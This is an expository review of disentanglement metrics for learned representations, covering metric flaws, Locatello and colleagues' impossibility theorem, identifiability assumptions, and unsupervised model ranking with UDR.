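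They recommend DCI with a random forest as the best all-round choice, though it needs careful tuning and was by far the slowest metric they tested. They also advise reporting modularity, compactness and informativeness as separate scores for each factor, because one average cannot show whether a model is mediocre on every factor or fails badly on one.

The right answer is debatable when someone rotates the axes of a perfectly separated representation. Every unit becomes a blend of factors, but the factors still vary independently along the old directions. Carbonneau and colleagues think that such a rotation should not lower a metric's score. That makes sense for a program that can rotate the axes back. But a person who reads the units one at a time would see only blends, so a low score is correct if the question is whether units match concepts.

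### Information that no single unit holds

*Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz, 2023) identifies two further errors. The first is in how metrics assign units to factors. For example, a dataset might contain blue and yellow squares and circles, and a model might have two units. The first unit is 0 for blue squares, 1 for yellow circles and random for the other two combinations, so it predicts colour and shape each with 75 per cent accuracy. The second unit is pure noise. Each factor has an MIG gap of about 0.19, because the first unit is the best one for both.

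If the model improves so that the second unit predicts shape with 70 per cent accuracy, it moves closer to one unit per factor. But MIG falls from 0.19 to 0.13, because the second-best unit for shape now carries information and the gap for shape shrinks to 0.07. SAP and the average of DCI disentanglement and completeness also fall. To fix this, Mahon and colleagues propose assigning all factors at once, each to a different unit. MCC already does this, but they did not include it in their comparison.

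The second error is that metrics which examine units singly miss what the units reveal only together, as in the scrambled representation. Mahon and colleagues propose two scores that use the new assignment:

- *Single-neuron classification* measures how accurately the assigned unit alone predicts its factor, adjusted for chance.
- *Neuron knockout* measures how much accuracy a small neural network loses when it has to predict the factor without the assigned unit.

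Single-neuron classification and knockout results should both be high, and the two tests work best together. In the scrambled representation, removing either unit makes its factor unpredictable, so knockout alone would give a perfect result. Single-neuron classification shows that the second unit, on its own, carries no information about shape. If a representation has a clean colour unit and two more units that jointly encode colour, knockout detects the extra encoding.

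Trained models did badly on these scores. On *3dshapes*, a data set of 480,000 images of coloured objects in a room, a network that used all units of a β-VAE predicted the factors with 99.8 per cent accuracy. A network that used only the assigned unit reached 19.9 per cent after the adjustment for chance. Removing that unit lowered accuracy by only 8 points, because the other units held almost everything the network needed. Mahon and colleagues point out that such a model has the advantage of still working after it loses a unit, whereas a perfectly compact one would lose the whole factor.

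To check their scores against a useful ability, the researchers tested whether a model can recognise new combinations of familiar features, as a person who has never seen a purple giraffe would still recognise its colour and shape. They removed every image with a certain combination of size and shape, trained a model on the rest, and trained a classifier on the model's units. They then tested the classifier on the missing combination. On 3dshapes, the classifier on β-VAE units got both size and shape right in 14.75 per cent of cases after adjustment for chance, compared with 99.85 per cent when the test images were selected at random. The best method reached about 30 per cent on 3dshapes, and no method reached 1 per cent on dSprites.

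Single-neuron classification scores correlated at 0.85 with success on this task, compared with 0.72 for knockout and 0.57 for MIG. These correlations come from only 18 data points (six methods on three data sets), and performance on two of the data sets was hardly ever above chance. On 3dshapes alone, with six points, the correlations were 0.85 for single-neuron classification, 0.82 for DCI completeness and 0.80 for MIG, too close to rank the metrics. The results do suggest that disentanglement scores have some relation to generalisation. Montero and colleagues had earlier found none, but they measured the pixel error of the decoder's images instead of testing the units.

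### Four properties and a resistor circuit

Joshi and colleagues examine the metrics most systematically, focusing on identifiability research, where researchers prove that a method recovers the true factors and use a metric meant to confirm it. Of the 62 papers from 2020 to 2025 that they reviewed, 25 used MCC, nine used *R²* and two used DCI. *R²* is the share of the variation in the factors that a predictor can explain from all the units together. It measures informativeness and gives a full score to any reversible linear blend of the factors, so it cannot distinguish separate units from rotated ones.

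They ask for four properties:

1. If the encoder stays the same, a change in the correlation between the factors should not change the score.
2. The score should be 1 if the representation recovers everything that can vary independently, and lower if anything independent is missing.
3. Extra units should not change the score if they leave the quality of recovery as it was.
4. Units that are unrelated to the factors should score about 0, whatever the number of units and samples.

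A resistor circuit explains the second property. Current flows through a resistor and heats it. An engineer can measure four quantities: the ambient temperature T, the resistance R, the current I and the voltage V. But two laws connect them:

R = R₀(1 + α(T − T₀)) and V = IR,

where R₀ is the resistance at the reference temperature T₀, and α describes the material. Anyone who knows T and I can calculate the other two, so the four factors have only two degrees of freedom. A model with units for T and I has lost nothing. A model with a further unit for V hasn't made a mistake either, since voltage is a perfectly good quantity to track. Joshi and colleagues argue that the right level of description depends on the task, and that nobody can read it off the representation.

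Their tests use constructed encoders, usually with five factors and 1,000 samples. None of the metrics has all four properties.

### Correlated factors

Suppose two factors have equal variance and a correlation of ρ, and two identical units both hold their sum. These units separate nothing. Joshi and colleagues derive that each unit has a correlation of

√((1 + ρ)/2)

with each factor. For independent factors this is 0.71, as in the earlier example of blended units. At ρ = 0.9 it is 0.97, and at ρ = 0.99 it is more than 0.99, so MCC approaches 1 for a fully entangled pair. When two factors nearly always move together, any blend of them is nearly the same as either one. In the experiments, MCC for entangled encoders rose as high as 0.97.

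A unit that blends two correlated factors is good enough as long as the correlation lasts. Joshi and colleagues mention a thermostat that links a circuit's temperature to its current. While the thermostat is on, a blended unit would seem to track only temperature. Turning the thermostat off would show that the unit also tracks the current.

MIG makes the opposite error. With an encoder that gives every factor its own unit, MIG fell from about 0.8 for independent factors to about 0.2 at a correlation of 0.99. When factors are correlated, the unit for one factor also carries a lot of information about the others, which shrinks the gaps that MIG measures. For two normally distributed factors, that unit carries only 0.2 bits about the other factor at a correlation of 0.5, but 2.8 bits at 0.99. Even for independent factors, 0.8 is too low for a perfect encoder, presumably because of binning and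 sampling error.

DCI disentanglement distinguished encoders that separate the factors from encoders that blend them, but with ten factors it fell almost to 0 at even moderate blending. Joshi and colleagues count this as a false negative, because a blend that loses no information then scores like a useless encoder. A low score is correct if the goal is for each unit to mean one thing, but a score near 0 no longer shows how severe the blending is. R² did not change with the correlation between factors. Joshi and colleagues recommend it for correlated factors, but it does not measure whether single units match single factors.

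### Dropped and redundant factors

To test the second property, Joshi and colleagues kept some of ten factors as perfect units and dropped the others. MCC was 1 even when only one factor remained, because it averages only over matched pairs and these representations, unlike the colour-only one, have no constant unit to lower the average. With independent factors, R² was roughly the share of factors that remained.

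The paper gives contradictory accounts of DCI disentanglement. A proof in the appendix and the summary of results say the score stays at 1 even if nine of ten factors are missing, while the captions of two plots say it falls with each factor dropped. The proof follows from the formula, because a factor that no unit predicts has an importance of 0 for every unit and so does not affect the average. The plots may differ because common tree-based software scales the importances for each factor to add up to 1, even when the predictor has learned nothing. Whichever way a given program behaves, DCI disentanglement can be safely interpreted only alongside informativeness, which does fall when factors are missing.

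Redundant factors, which can be computed from other factors, raise a different problem. When one factor was the cube of another, an encoder could drop the cube without losing information, and R² and DCI stayed near 1 because the predictor reconstructed it from the remaining unit. Resistance in the circuit is redundant in the same way, since temperature alone determines it. Voltage depends on both current and resistance, and when an encoder left out a factor of this kind, both scores fell even though no information was lost. Joshi and colleagues conclude that no current metric detects this second kind of redundancy. A predictor that learned to multiply current by resistance ought to detect it, so the result may partly reflect the predictors and the sample size.

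Keeping a redundant factor can also lower the DCI disentanglement score of a perfect encoder. If the encoder has separate units for a factor and its cube, a flexible predictor can use either unit to predict either factor. Importance then spreads over both units, and the score drops below 1. More samples did not remove this drop. A linear predictor would avoid it, because each factor's own unit already fits it exactly.

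### More units than factors

Many models have far more units than labelled factors. Joshi and colleagues made every unit a linear blend of five factors and increased the number of units. DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 units per factor to about 0.80 with ten units per factor, although every unit was still a blend.

They don't derive this increase, but chance probably explains much of it. Among seven random blends of five independent factors, the one closest to a given factor typically has a correlation of roughly 0.7 with it, and with 50 blends this rises to roughly 0.9. A predictor that favours the most useful units will concentrate importance on these chance matches, which makes the table of importances look clean. MCC also rises for entangled encoders because it too picks the best match from a larger pool.

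MCC fell, however, when several units encoded the same factor, even though no unit mixed factors. It was about 0.85 with two units per factor, a sine and a cosine, and about 0.65 with ten, each active only in its own part of the factor's range. The factors remained fully recoverable, but MCC pairs each factor with a single unit, and each unit captured less of the factor as units were added. DCI disentanglement stayed near 1, as it should for modular units, although adding units to a bad code had raised its DCI score.

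### How high noise can score

In the last test the units were random numbers with no relation to the factors. MCC reached 0.83 when there were half as many units as samples. Two unrelated variables rarely have a correlation of exactly 0 in a finite sample. With n samples, the accidental correlations have a spread of about 1/√n. MCC then searches all m units for the best match to each factor, and the largest of many accidents is about

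√(2 ln m / n).

Joshi and colleagues compare this approximation with the scores they measured:

| Units divided by samples | MCC of noise, predicted | MCC of noise, measured |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.21 | about 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | about 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | about 0.83 |
| 1.0 | 0.68 | about 0.95 |

The measured values are much higher than the predicted ones. The paper attributes this difference to small samples. The predictions fit a case with ten units, where a ratio of 0.5 means only 20 samples.

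This matters for the rule they draw from the test, that MCC is unreliable when there is more than one unit per ten samples. Their formula depends on the logarithm of the number of units, so the ratio of units to samples does not determine the result by itself. With 500 units and 1,000 samples, the ratio is again 0.5, but the formula gives a noise score of about 0.11. The figure of 0.83 shows the risk of using very few samples, and not every model with half as many units as samples will produce it.

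Their other recommendation, which avoids the problem, is to compute every metric again on random units, with the same numbers of units, factors and samples, and report both results. An MCC of 0.6 means much more if noise scores 0.1 than if it scores 0.5. This *noise baseline* would also expose Lasso-based DCI scores like those that Carbonneau and colleagues found. R² stayed near 0 on noise throughout, because it is measured on samples that the predictor was not trained on.

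### From constructed to trained representations

Constructed encoders can show that a metric can fail but not how often it does, because training may rarely produce the arrangements that researchers choose to break it. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge this and leave a systematic study of trained encoders to future work. They also did not test discrete factors, such as the shape in dSprites, or encoders with random outputs, such as a VAE.

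Some of the conditions are easy to check in advance. Joshi and colleagues consider MCC, DCI and R² all reliable when the factors are independent, there are as many units as factors, and samples are plentiful. dSprites has five factors, which are independent by design, so a model with ten units has two per factor. At that ratio, blended units still scored below separate ones in the constructed tests. The conditions may not hold for photographs and text, because their properties tend to occur together and the models trained on them have far more units.

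For trained models, the best evidence here comes from Mahon and colleagues, who found β-VAEs in which one unit was the most informative about two factors, and others in which most of the information about a factor remained after the unit assigned to it was removed. These arrangements cause the two errors the paper describes, so those errors can occur in trained models and not only in theory.

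## Why disentangled units cannot be learned or selected without assumptions

The main scores need labels, but the image models that researchers evaluate with them usually learn without any. Locatello and colleagues proved that, without assumptions about both the model and the data, the set of factors that the units should match cannot be determined from unlabelled images, however many there are. More training images alone are therefore not enough to fix the problem that Mahon and colleagues found in some β-VAEs, where one unit was the most informative about two factors.

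### One dot, two sets of coordinates

Consider pictures that show a single dot. One program makes them by drawing two independent numbers, z₁ and z₂, from bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1. It uses z₁ as the dot's horizontal position and z₂ as its vertical position. A second program also draws two independent numbers from the same bell curves, but uses them as positions along the two diagonals:

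u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

Many dots from the first program, plotted together, would form a round cloud, which looks the same after a 45-degree turn. Both programs therefore produce every picture with the same probability, so nobody could tell from the pictures alone which program had made them.

Now suppose a model trained on these pictures has one unit for horizontal position and one for vertical position. It separates the first program's factors perfectly. But each unit has a correlation of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with each of the second program's factors. For two jointly normal variables with correlation ρ, the mutual information is

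−½ log₂(1 − ρ²),

which comes to 0.5 bits here. Both units carry half a bit about the first diagonal and half a bit about the second, so both gaps are 0 and so is the MIG. The same model would get the best or the worst possible score, depending on which program supplied the labels.

### The theorem and its proof

Locatello and colleagues showed that every set of independent continuous factors has such rivals. Let z = (z₁, …, z_d) be two or more factors whose joint density is the product of their separate densities. Then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f from the range of z to itself for which

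∂fᵢ(u)/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j and almost every u, and

P(f(z) ≤ u) = P(z ≤ u) for every u.

The first condition means that a small change in any old factor changes every new factor. The second means that the new factors have the same joint distribution as the old ones, so they are independent too.

The proof constructs f in four steps:

1. Replace each factor's value by its percentile. Whatever the original distributions were, the percentiles are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Call this step g.
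2. Replace each percentile by the value that has that percentile on a standard bell curve. The factors now form a round cloud. Call this step h.
3. Multiply by an orthogonal matrix A, which rotates or reflects the cloud, and choose one without zeros. The cloud keeps its shape, but every new coordinate is a weighted sum of all the old ones.
4. Undo step 2, then step 1, to return to the original scales.

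In symbols, f(z) = g⁻¹(h⁻¹(A h(g(z)))).

For step 3, Locatello and colleagues use A = I − 2vvᵀ, where v is a column of numbers whose squares add up to 1. The first number is √α, where α can be anything between 0 and 0.5, and the others are all equal. Each α gives a different matrix and therefore a different f, so there are infinitely many choices of f. With two factors and α ≈ 0.146, the matrix produces the two diagonals of the dot example, apart from their order and signs.

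Steps 1, 2 and 4 extend the argument to factors that don't follow a bell curve. For example, two factors spread evenly between 0 and 1 might have the values 0.9 and 0.5. The same percentiles on a standard bell curve are at 1.28 and 0. Rotating these by 45 degrees gives 0.91 and −0.91, and converting back to percentiles gives new factors of 0.82 and 0.18. If only the second original factor rises, from 0.5 to 0.6, both new factors change, to 0.86 and 0.23. Each original factor again shares half a bit of information with each new one, because rescaling variables one at a time does not affect mutual information.

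The images stay the same because a second image generator can undo the mixing. If the original generator produces the image G(z) from the factors z, the second recovers z from the new factors with the inverse of f and produces the same image. Both sets of factors have the same distribution, but a representation that is disentangled with respect to one set must be entangled with respect to the other.

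*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) contrasts this with learning from labels. With unlimited labelled examples, even a simple method such as a nearest-neighbour classifier approaches the best possible accuracy. But even unlimited unlabelled images give no basis for choosing between the two generators.

The theorem covers continuous factors, but a similar problem arises with the coloured shapes used earlier. Colour and shape are distributed like two independent fair coin flips, and so are colour and "colour XOR shape". The scrambled representation, which scored 0.5 on MIG, would score 1 if the second pair were the labelled factors.

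### The older problem of separating signals

Statisticians faced the same difficulty in *independent component analysis* (ICA), which tries to recover independent signals from mixtures of them, such as two voices from the recordings of two microphones. *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1998) showed that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing can be any function. A fuller version appeared in 1999.

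One of their constructions takes any two observed variables and computes from them a new variable that is independent of the first. For example, taller people tend to weigh more, but a person's weight percentile among people of the same height is independent of height. So height and this percentile could be the two independent components. But one could equally start with weight and compute each person's height percentile among people of the same weight. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018), by Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, calls it absurd that, judged by independence alone, any observed variable could be an independent component.

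Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem will not surprise readers who know this literature. They add an explicit construction of two sets of factors in which every member of one set depends on every member of the other.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is about learning without labels, so it does not undermine the scores themselves. Anyone with labels for horizontal and vertical position can use MIG to tell a model that uses those coordinates from one that uses the diagonals. The theorem also proves only that rival solutions exist and does not establish how often training will produce them.

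Real data may also have structure that favours one solution. Locatello and colleagues conclude that assumptions, or *inductive biases*, are needed about both the model and the data. The model's bias makes training settle on particular solutions, and matching structure in the data makes those solutions the right ones.

VAEs have a bias of this kind, although nobody designed it for the purpose. Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, summarise an analysis by Rolínek and colleagues, who traced the separation of factors to details of how researchers implement VAEs. These details push the decoder to behave, near each image, like *principal component analysis* (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions in data and ranks them by how much variation they account for. Units then separate factors that change the pixels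 by different amounts, as Burgess and colleagues had conjectured.

This suggests that the bias should fail when two factors change the pixels equally, as the two coordinates of a round dot do, because PCA then does not distinguish the factors from their diagonal combinations.

### Assumptions that make factors recoverable

Every identifiability result needs conditions that exclude the rival solutions in the theorem.

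The simplest condition concerns the shape of the cloud. If the dots are spread evenly over a square instead of following bell curves, a 45-degree turn can be detected. A dot at the far end of one diagonal must be in the middle of the other, so the diagonal coordinates are no longer independent. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) reviews the general rule for linear mixtures, which is that non-normal factors can be recovered but a rotation of normally distributed factors can't be detected. The theorem still holds for non-normal factors, because f can bend and stretch the square as well as turn it.

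**Local isometry.** *When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?* (Horan, Richardson and Weiss, 2021) excludes the bending by assuming that a small step in the factors produces an equally large step in the image, whatever the starting point and direction. In symbols, the matrix J of the image's derivatives with respect to the factors satisfies JᵀJ = I. Pictures of a white square moving over a black background have this property. The paper's theorem also allows each factor to be rescaled separately, for instance by replacing position with its logarithm.

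Their method finds each image's nearest neighbours, runs PCA within each neighbourhood and joins the results into one map of the whole data set. With unlimited data, this recovers linear mixtures of the factors. ICA then separates the factors by searching for the directions in which the data look least like a bell curve. This works because a mixture of independent variables is generally closer to a bell curve than the variables themselves are.

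Horan and colleagues tested this on eight sets of 3,000 realistic generated images. In each set, two factors varied independently. On the set where the factors were a cat's fur colour and pose, their method reached an MCC of 0.97, while an autoencoder reached 0.39. Across all eight sets, the autoencoders did no better than ordinary PCA.

These were favourable conditions. The researchers had chosen the factors from perpendicular directions inside the generator and sampled them evenly, so the factors were not normally distributed. Horan and colleagues acknowledge that 3,000 images cover two factors very densely and that sampling noise can mislead such methods when data are sparser. They also note that any smooth family of images has an approximately isometric description. The key assumption is that this description matches the factors somebody wants.

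**Small violations.** Real images will satisfy such conditions only roughly. Buchholz and Schölkopf (2024), in *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning*, prove that the isometry result degrades gradually. For independent, non-normal factors, a suitable method can reach

MCC ≥ 1 − CΘ²,

where Θ measures how far the images are from local isometry and C does not depend on how the factors generate the images. If Θ is large, the right-hand side is negative and guarantees nothing.

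Other identifiability results can fail when their assumptions are even slightly violated. One assumes that the image is a piecewise linear function of the factors, but such functions can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, including the rival solutions. Buchholz and Schölkopf illustrated the problem with two normally distributed factors and a piecewise linear function that approximately rotates points by an angle depending on their distance from the centre. In theory, the factors could be recovered up to a linear blend. Even when the researchers started a VAE at the true solution, training moved it to a simpler one, an ordinary rotation of the data.

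*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) makes weaker assumptions about the data. It assumes that the decoder stretches or shrinks small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. Two perfectly trained models then have the same units up to a rotation or reflection and an error proportional to √(2L + L²). Even when L is only 0.01, the square root is 0.14. ICA can remove most of the remaining rotation. If the process behind the data satisfies a similar condition and the model reconstructs the data perfectly, the units also match the true factors. On synthetic benchmarks, a plain autoencoder followed by ICA was competitive with some of the best disentanglement methods. On microscope images of cells, ICA separated biological differences from differences between laboratory batches, which improved performance on new data.

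Even normally distributed factors can be recovered if the spread of a factor changes over time. Suppose the dot's horizontal and vertical positions are always independent, and both have a variance of 1 in calm weather, but the horizontal variance rises to 4 in wind. The diagonals are also independent in calm weather, but their correlation is −0.6 in wind. A method that looks for factors that are independent within each period will therefore reject the diagonals.

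*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* extends the idea to any other observed variable, such as a class label, that changes the factors' distributions in a sufficiently varied way. In *Publications*, his annotated list of papers, Hyvärinen describes two methods that recover the components from different kinds of temporal structure. Locatello and colleagues also recommend weak supervision, which can be as little as knowing which images belong together. For the dot, pairs of pictures that differ in only one factor would be enough to rule out the diagonal coordinates, because a purely horizontal movement changes both of them.

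Other results assume that each observed variable depends on only some of the factors. For a given factor, one condition in *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) requires a group of observed variables that together depend on all the factors. Exactly one variable in the group must depend on the given factor, and any other factor that affects this variable must also affect another variable in the group. In a room full of sensors, humidity would meet this condition if it affected only the hygrometer, even if temperature affected both the hygrometer and the thermometer.

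*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) drops the requirement that factors be independent. Instead, it combines an orthogonality condition on how the factors act on the data with the assumption that every combination of factor values is possible. Altitude and temperature are correlated in nature, but they count as separate factors because a heated room on a mountain is possible. In the square of dots, the assumption rules out the two diagonals as factors, because no dot can be at the far end of both.

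These results often concern only small changes around a single input, so a unit could still track size in one region of the data and rotation in another. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) gives topological conditions that rule this out. Roughly, the range of possible factor values must have no gaps or holes, and it must stay connected when only some of the factors vary.

The true factors can be recovered under many assumptions, but we have to know that one of them holds. Nelson and colleagues note that the condition behind one well-known result cannot be checked without access to the true factors, and that their own condition on the decoder is hard to test. Buchholz and Schölkopf wrote that the field still lacked algorithms that recover the true factors of complex data beyond toy settings. Even a correct guarantee covers only the factors in the mathematical model, which need not be the concepts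 people use.

### An experiment with more than 12,000 models

Locatello and colleagues compared six variants of the VAE, each with its own penalty, to find out how well the biases of existing methods work in practice. They trained every variant on seven image data sets, at six penalty strengths and with 50 random seeds for the starting weights, which makes 12,600 combinations. All models had ten units and the same network design, so that differences in score would come from the method, the penalty strength or the seed.

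The penalties partly worked as their designers intended, making the random draws from the units largely uncorrelated. But as the penalty grew, the means of the units' bell curves, which the scores use, became more correlated for most methods. The clearest exception was a method that directly penalises correlation between the means.

#### Agreement between metrics

The metric that disagreed with the other five is confusingly called Modularity. For each unit, it squares the information about every factor except the top one, the factor the unit is most informative about, and averages these squares. It then divides the average by the squared information about the top factor and subtracts the result from 1. With five factors, a unit that is equally informative about two and uninformative about the rest scores 0.75, while PosDis would give it 0. A unit with almost no information can also score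 well, as it can with Kaszyński's version of PosDis. Either property may help explain the disagreement, though the experiment did not test this.

Among the other five, the closest pairs were BetaVAE with FactorVAE and MIG with DCI disentanglement. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, the longer version of the study, extended the experiment to more than 14,000 models and eight data sets. It traced the differences between metrics partly to different definitions of disentanglement and partly to different ways of estimating the relation between units and factors.

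#### Method, penalty strength and luck

Locatello and colleagues measured how much of the variation in scores came from the method, the penalty strength and the random seed. On average across metrics and data sets, the method alone explained 37 per cent. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41 per cent. Because of the seed, a run with a poor penalty strength often scored higher than a run with a good one.

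The averages hide large differences between data sets. For MIG, the shares were:

| Data set | Method | Added by penalty strength | Left to the seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 26% | 46% | 28% |
| dSprites, random colours | 26% | 50% | 24% |
| dSprites, noisy background | 11% | 18% | 71% |
| dSprites, painting as background | 45% | 21% | 34% |
| 3dshapes | 20% | 39% | 41% |
| Cars3D (toy cars) | 34% | 25% | 41% |
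| SmallNORB (photographs of toys) | 71% | 17% | 12% |

Luck mattered more than the method on the noisy dSprites images, but the method accounted for most of the variation in scores on SmallNORB, so the common summary that luck matters more does not hold for every data set. No method was consistently the best across data sets and metrics. The method can also account for a large share of the variation because one method did badly, as one of the six did on dSprites with a painting in the background.

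#### Choosing a model without labels

Since runs differ so much, a user needs a way to find the good ones. Locatello and colleagues found no consistent relation between the disentanglement scores and quantities that training already provides, such as the reconstruction error or the size of the penalty.

They then tested whether good settings carry over from data with labels to data without. In each of 10,000 trials, they picked the method and penalty strength with the highest score on one data set and one metric. They trained nothing new, but compared a model with that setting and a different seed against a randomly chosen model. The selected setting did at least as well in the following shares of trials:

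| | Same data set | Different data set |
|---|---|---|
| Same metric | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different metric | 62.6% | 54.9% |

A random choice would do at least as well about half of the time, so the 80.7 per cent shows that settings matter. But reaching that figure requires labels for the data set, and somebody who has those labels could use them in training. The right-hand column covers the user's actual situation, a new data set with no labels. Even with a good setting, the user still doesn't know which of its 50 seeds turned out well.

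#### Learning from few examples

One of the main arguments for disentangled representations is that they should reduce the number of examples needed for later learning. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the factors from each model's units and divided the accuracy after 100 examples by the accuracy after 10,000. Higher disentanglement scores were not reliably associated with higher ratios. Exceptions included MIG and DCI disentanglement on 3dshapes when the classifier was an ensemble of decision trees.

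The ratio is an imperfect measure because it can be higher for a useless representation than for a good one. A representation that gives 30 per cent accuracy after 100 examples and 33 per cent after 10,000 has a ratio of 0.91, while one that improves from 60 to 90 per cent has a ratio of only 0.67. Some of the models with the highest ratios in the experiment had poor accuracy. On the dSprites variants, models with better disentanglement scores tended to be more accurate, but this may be because some metrics partly measure informativeness.

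Locatello and colleagues also caution that few of their models were well disentangled, so models trained with labels might show a benefit. The study used a single network design and only image data, mostly synthetic, with a few independent factors.

### Ranking models by agreement between runs

Duan and colleagues replied that good models can be found without labels. Their method, *Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking* (UDR), relies on the idea that disentangled models resemble one another more than entangled models do. Units that appear in several training runs are therefore probably the disentangled ones.

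The calculation has four steps:

1. Train models with several settings and several random seeds per setting.
2. Pair each model with others that have the same setting but different seeds.
3. For each pair, measure how closely every unit of one model corresponds to every unit of the other, ignoring signs. Reward pairs in which each unit has one strong partner and no others.
4. Give each model the median of its pair scores.

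Units that hardly depart from the prior don't count.

Step 3 squares each unit's strongest match, divides the result by the sum of all that unit's matches, and averages over the informative units of both models. If two runs both learn horizontal and vertical position, even in a different order, each unit has one match of 1 and one of 0, and the pair scores 1. If one run learns the diagonals instead, every match is about 0.7 and the pair scores about 0.35.

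Duan and colleagues tested UDR on 5,400 models, using Locatello and colleagues' trained models for dSprites and 3dshapes. The average rank correlation between UDR and four labelled metrics was 0.54, or 0.60 when each model was also compared with models with other settings. The labelled metrics' average correlation with one another was not much higher, at 0.67. Five comparisons per model were enough for a reasonable ranking.

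UDR also predicted usefulness on two tasks, with a correlation of 0.80 with the fairness of a classifier and 0.56 with how quickly a reinforcement-learning agent learned. The model UDR ranked best needed about 66 per cent fewer steps to reach a 90 per cent success rate than the one it ranked worst. This is more encouraging than the result of Locatello and colleagues on learning from few examples, but the task and the measure of efficiency were different.

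UDR is consistent with the theorem because it relies on the kind of assumption the theorem requires. Disentangled runs resemble one another only if something leads them all to the same solution. For VAEs, Duan and colleagues attribute this to the PCA-like bias that Rolínek and colleagues described, but that analysis had been verified only for β-VAE, and the evidence that entangled models differ from one another was mostly empirical. If a bias led every run to the same mixture of factors, UDR would give that mixture a high score.

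The method has other weaknesses, which Duan and colleagues list themselves:

- It cannot recognise a single good model among bad ones, because no other run agrees with it. When it compares only runs with the same setting, it also pulls their scores towards the group's average. This limits its use for the problem that Locatello and colleagues found hardest, telling good seeds from bad.
- It doesn't penalise missing factors, and models that learn only some of them often score higher.
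- It assumes that factors are continuous quantities that rise or fall steadily with the unit, which the shape factor in dSprites is not.

Duan and colleagues consider it an advantage that UDR needs no official list of factors. Colour can be described by hue, saturation and brightness or by amounts of red, green and blue. A metric that relies on labels penalises a model for learning the description missing from its list. UDR accepts either description if the runs agree on it, but it doesn't show which one the model learned.

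Nelson and colleagues call it *statistical identifiability* when repeated training leads to the same representation, and *structural identifiability* when the representation matches the factors behind the data. UDR measures the first as evidence for the second. Even the first may not hold for individual units. Nelson and colleagues cite a result by Roeder and colleagues that GPT-type language models, if trained perfectly on unlimited data, have the same representation in the layer before the output, up to an unknown linear transformation. Such a transformation can mix every unit with every other, so two models with equivalent representations may not share a single unit.

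*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) uses UDR to choose the learning rate and sparsity setting of a network trained on a language model's activations. Where labels were available for comparison, settings with a higher UDR typically also had a higher MCC.

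## Whether a labelled factor is a human concept

The person who wrote the drawing program chose the list of factors for the benchmark images. The impossibility theorem guarantees that alternative lists exist, but the factors on many of them are mixtures that nobody has a name for. The problem for the scores is harder when people have names for the factors on both lists. For example, a hiker may give a hut's position by its grid coordinates, or by its distance and direction from the camp.

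### Two descriptions of one position

Take the dot from the previous section again, with a horizontal position x and a vertical position y that come independently from standard bell curves. Their joint density is

p(x, y) = (1/2π) exp(−(x² + y²)/2),

which depends only on the distance from the centre. Now describe the same dots by their distance r from the centre and their angle θ. A small patch of the picture has the area r dr dθ, so the density becomes

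p(r, θ) = r exp(−r²/2) × 1/2π.

This is a function of r times a constant, so distance and angle are also independent, and all angles are equally likely.

Consider a model with two units, one equal to r and the other to θ. The radius carries about 1.3 bits of information about x and, by symmetry, the same about y. The angle carries about 1.7 bits about each. Each unit is equally informative about both labels, so PosDis is 0. For MIG, the angle keeps a lead of 0.4 bits over the radius. If we sort x into 20 equally full bins, its entropy is 4.3 bits and MIG is about 0.1. All the scores are perfect if the labels are distance and angle:

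| Score for units that hold r and θ | Labels x and y | Labels r and θ |
|---|---|---|
| MIG | about 0.1 | 1 |
| PosDis | 0 | 1 |
| DCI disentanglement | about 0 | 1 |
| DCI informativeness (flexible predictor) | 1 | 1 |
| MCC | 0.35 | 1 |

Informativeness stays at 1 because the labels can be computed from the units, using x = r cos θ and y = r sin θ. The MCC is 0.35 when angles run from −180 to 180 degrees, with 0 pointing right. The angle then has a correlation of 0.69 with y, and the radius has none with x.

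*Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024) reports a similar difference in a trained model of motion perception. Several units had a low disentanglement score, about 0.38, when the labels were the horizontal and vertical components of velocity. Those units encoded the speed of the observer's own movement, regardless of direction, and they scored about 0.81 when the labels were speed and direction. An animal chooses its direction and speed when it moves, so these labels may be more natural for a brain.

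*Disentangling Action Sequences* (2020) reports the converse experiment, in which the labels changed and the learned representation did not. The images showed a small rectangle in different places, with its position labelled either by x and y or by distance and angle. Turning the rectangle itself by 45 degrees did change the representation, although the position labels stayed the same. So the model responded to how the pixels changed, not to the list of factors. But labels can influence the result if they are used in training. *WeLa-VAE* (2020) used coarse labels, such as the region of the picture that contains the object, to steer a model towards either x and y or distance and angle. Because the usual disentanglement metrics don't suit distance and angle, the paper converts the learned units to x and y and measures the error instead.

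### Can the data pick the right list?

Under further assumptions, some identifiability results would single out one of the two descriptions. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* argues that x and y are preferable for describing a ball on a field because all combinations of their values are possible. Distance and angle fail this test on a rectangular field, where a ball as far from the centre as a corner can only be in one of four directions. But x and y fail it on a circular field, where a ball at the far right cannot also be at the top. Spectators would hardly change how they talk about the ball if the field were a different shape.

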